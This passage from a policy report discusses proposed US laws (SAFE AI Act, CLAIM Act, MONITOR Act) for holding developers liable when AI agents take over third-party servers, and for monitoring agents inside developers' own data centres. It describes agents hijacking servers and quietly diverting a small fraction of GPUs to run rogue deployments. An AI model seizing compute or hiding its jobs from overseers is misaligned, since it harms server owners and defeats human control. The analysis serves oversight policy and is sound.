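A stranger whose server an agent had taken over would normally have no claim under the agent insurance described earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would fill that gap by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The law would also require incident reports, allow civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

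Unlike most technical controls, liability does not require anyone to predict how an agent will obtain a machine. The developer pays for the harm whether the agent used a stolen key or an open container, so it has a reason to prevent both. The victim's loss would also include the cost of investigating and cleaning up, which can far exceed the price of the computing time.

The word "unintended" could cause disputes when the developer isn't the operator. Suppose a customer gives an agent broad cloud credentials and tells it to finish a job by any means, and the agent takes over someone else's server. The developer could argue that the customer invited this, and the customer could argue that no reasonable model would have done it. Open models are a harder case because their developer can't monitor or withdraw copies that strangers run, and a foreign developer may have no American assets to pay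 a claim.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt dangerous models, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Bot Mutiny notes that a legal non-profit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

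### Inside a developer's own network

Identity checks and agent identifiers at outside clouds do not help when an agent starts a job in its own developer's data centre, where METR found small rogue deployments plausible in early 2026. Renting the data centre from a cloud company changes little, because the provider sees only one verified customer with a huge number of busy GPUs. If an agent diverts 8 of 50,000 GPUs, it is using 0.016% of them.

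Rules for developers can reach further. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, but that requirement alone wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only for research. An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, calls for a plan that would analyse models' ability to replicate themselves and outline continuous monitoring of AI hardware, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

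Testing a model before internal use wouldn't reveal which jobs its agents start afterwards. Evaluators would also need access to the company's cluster records, so they could ask employees to confirm a random sample of the jobs running under their names.
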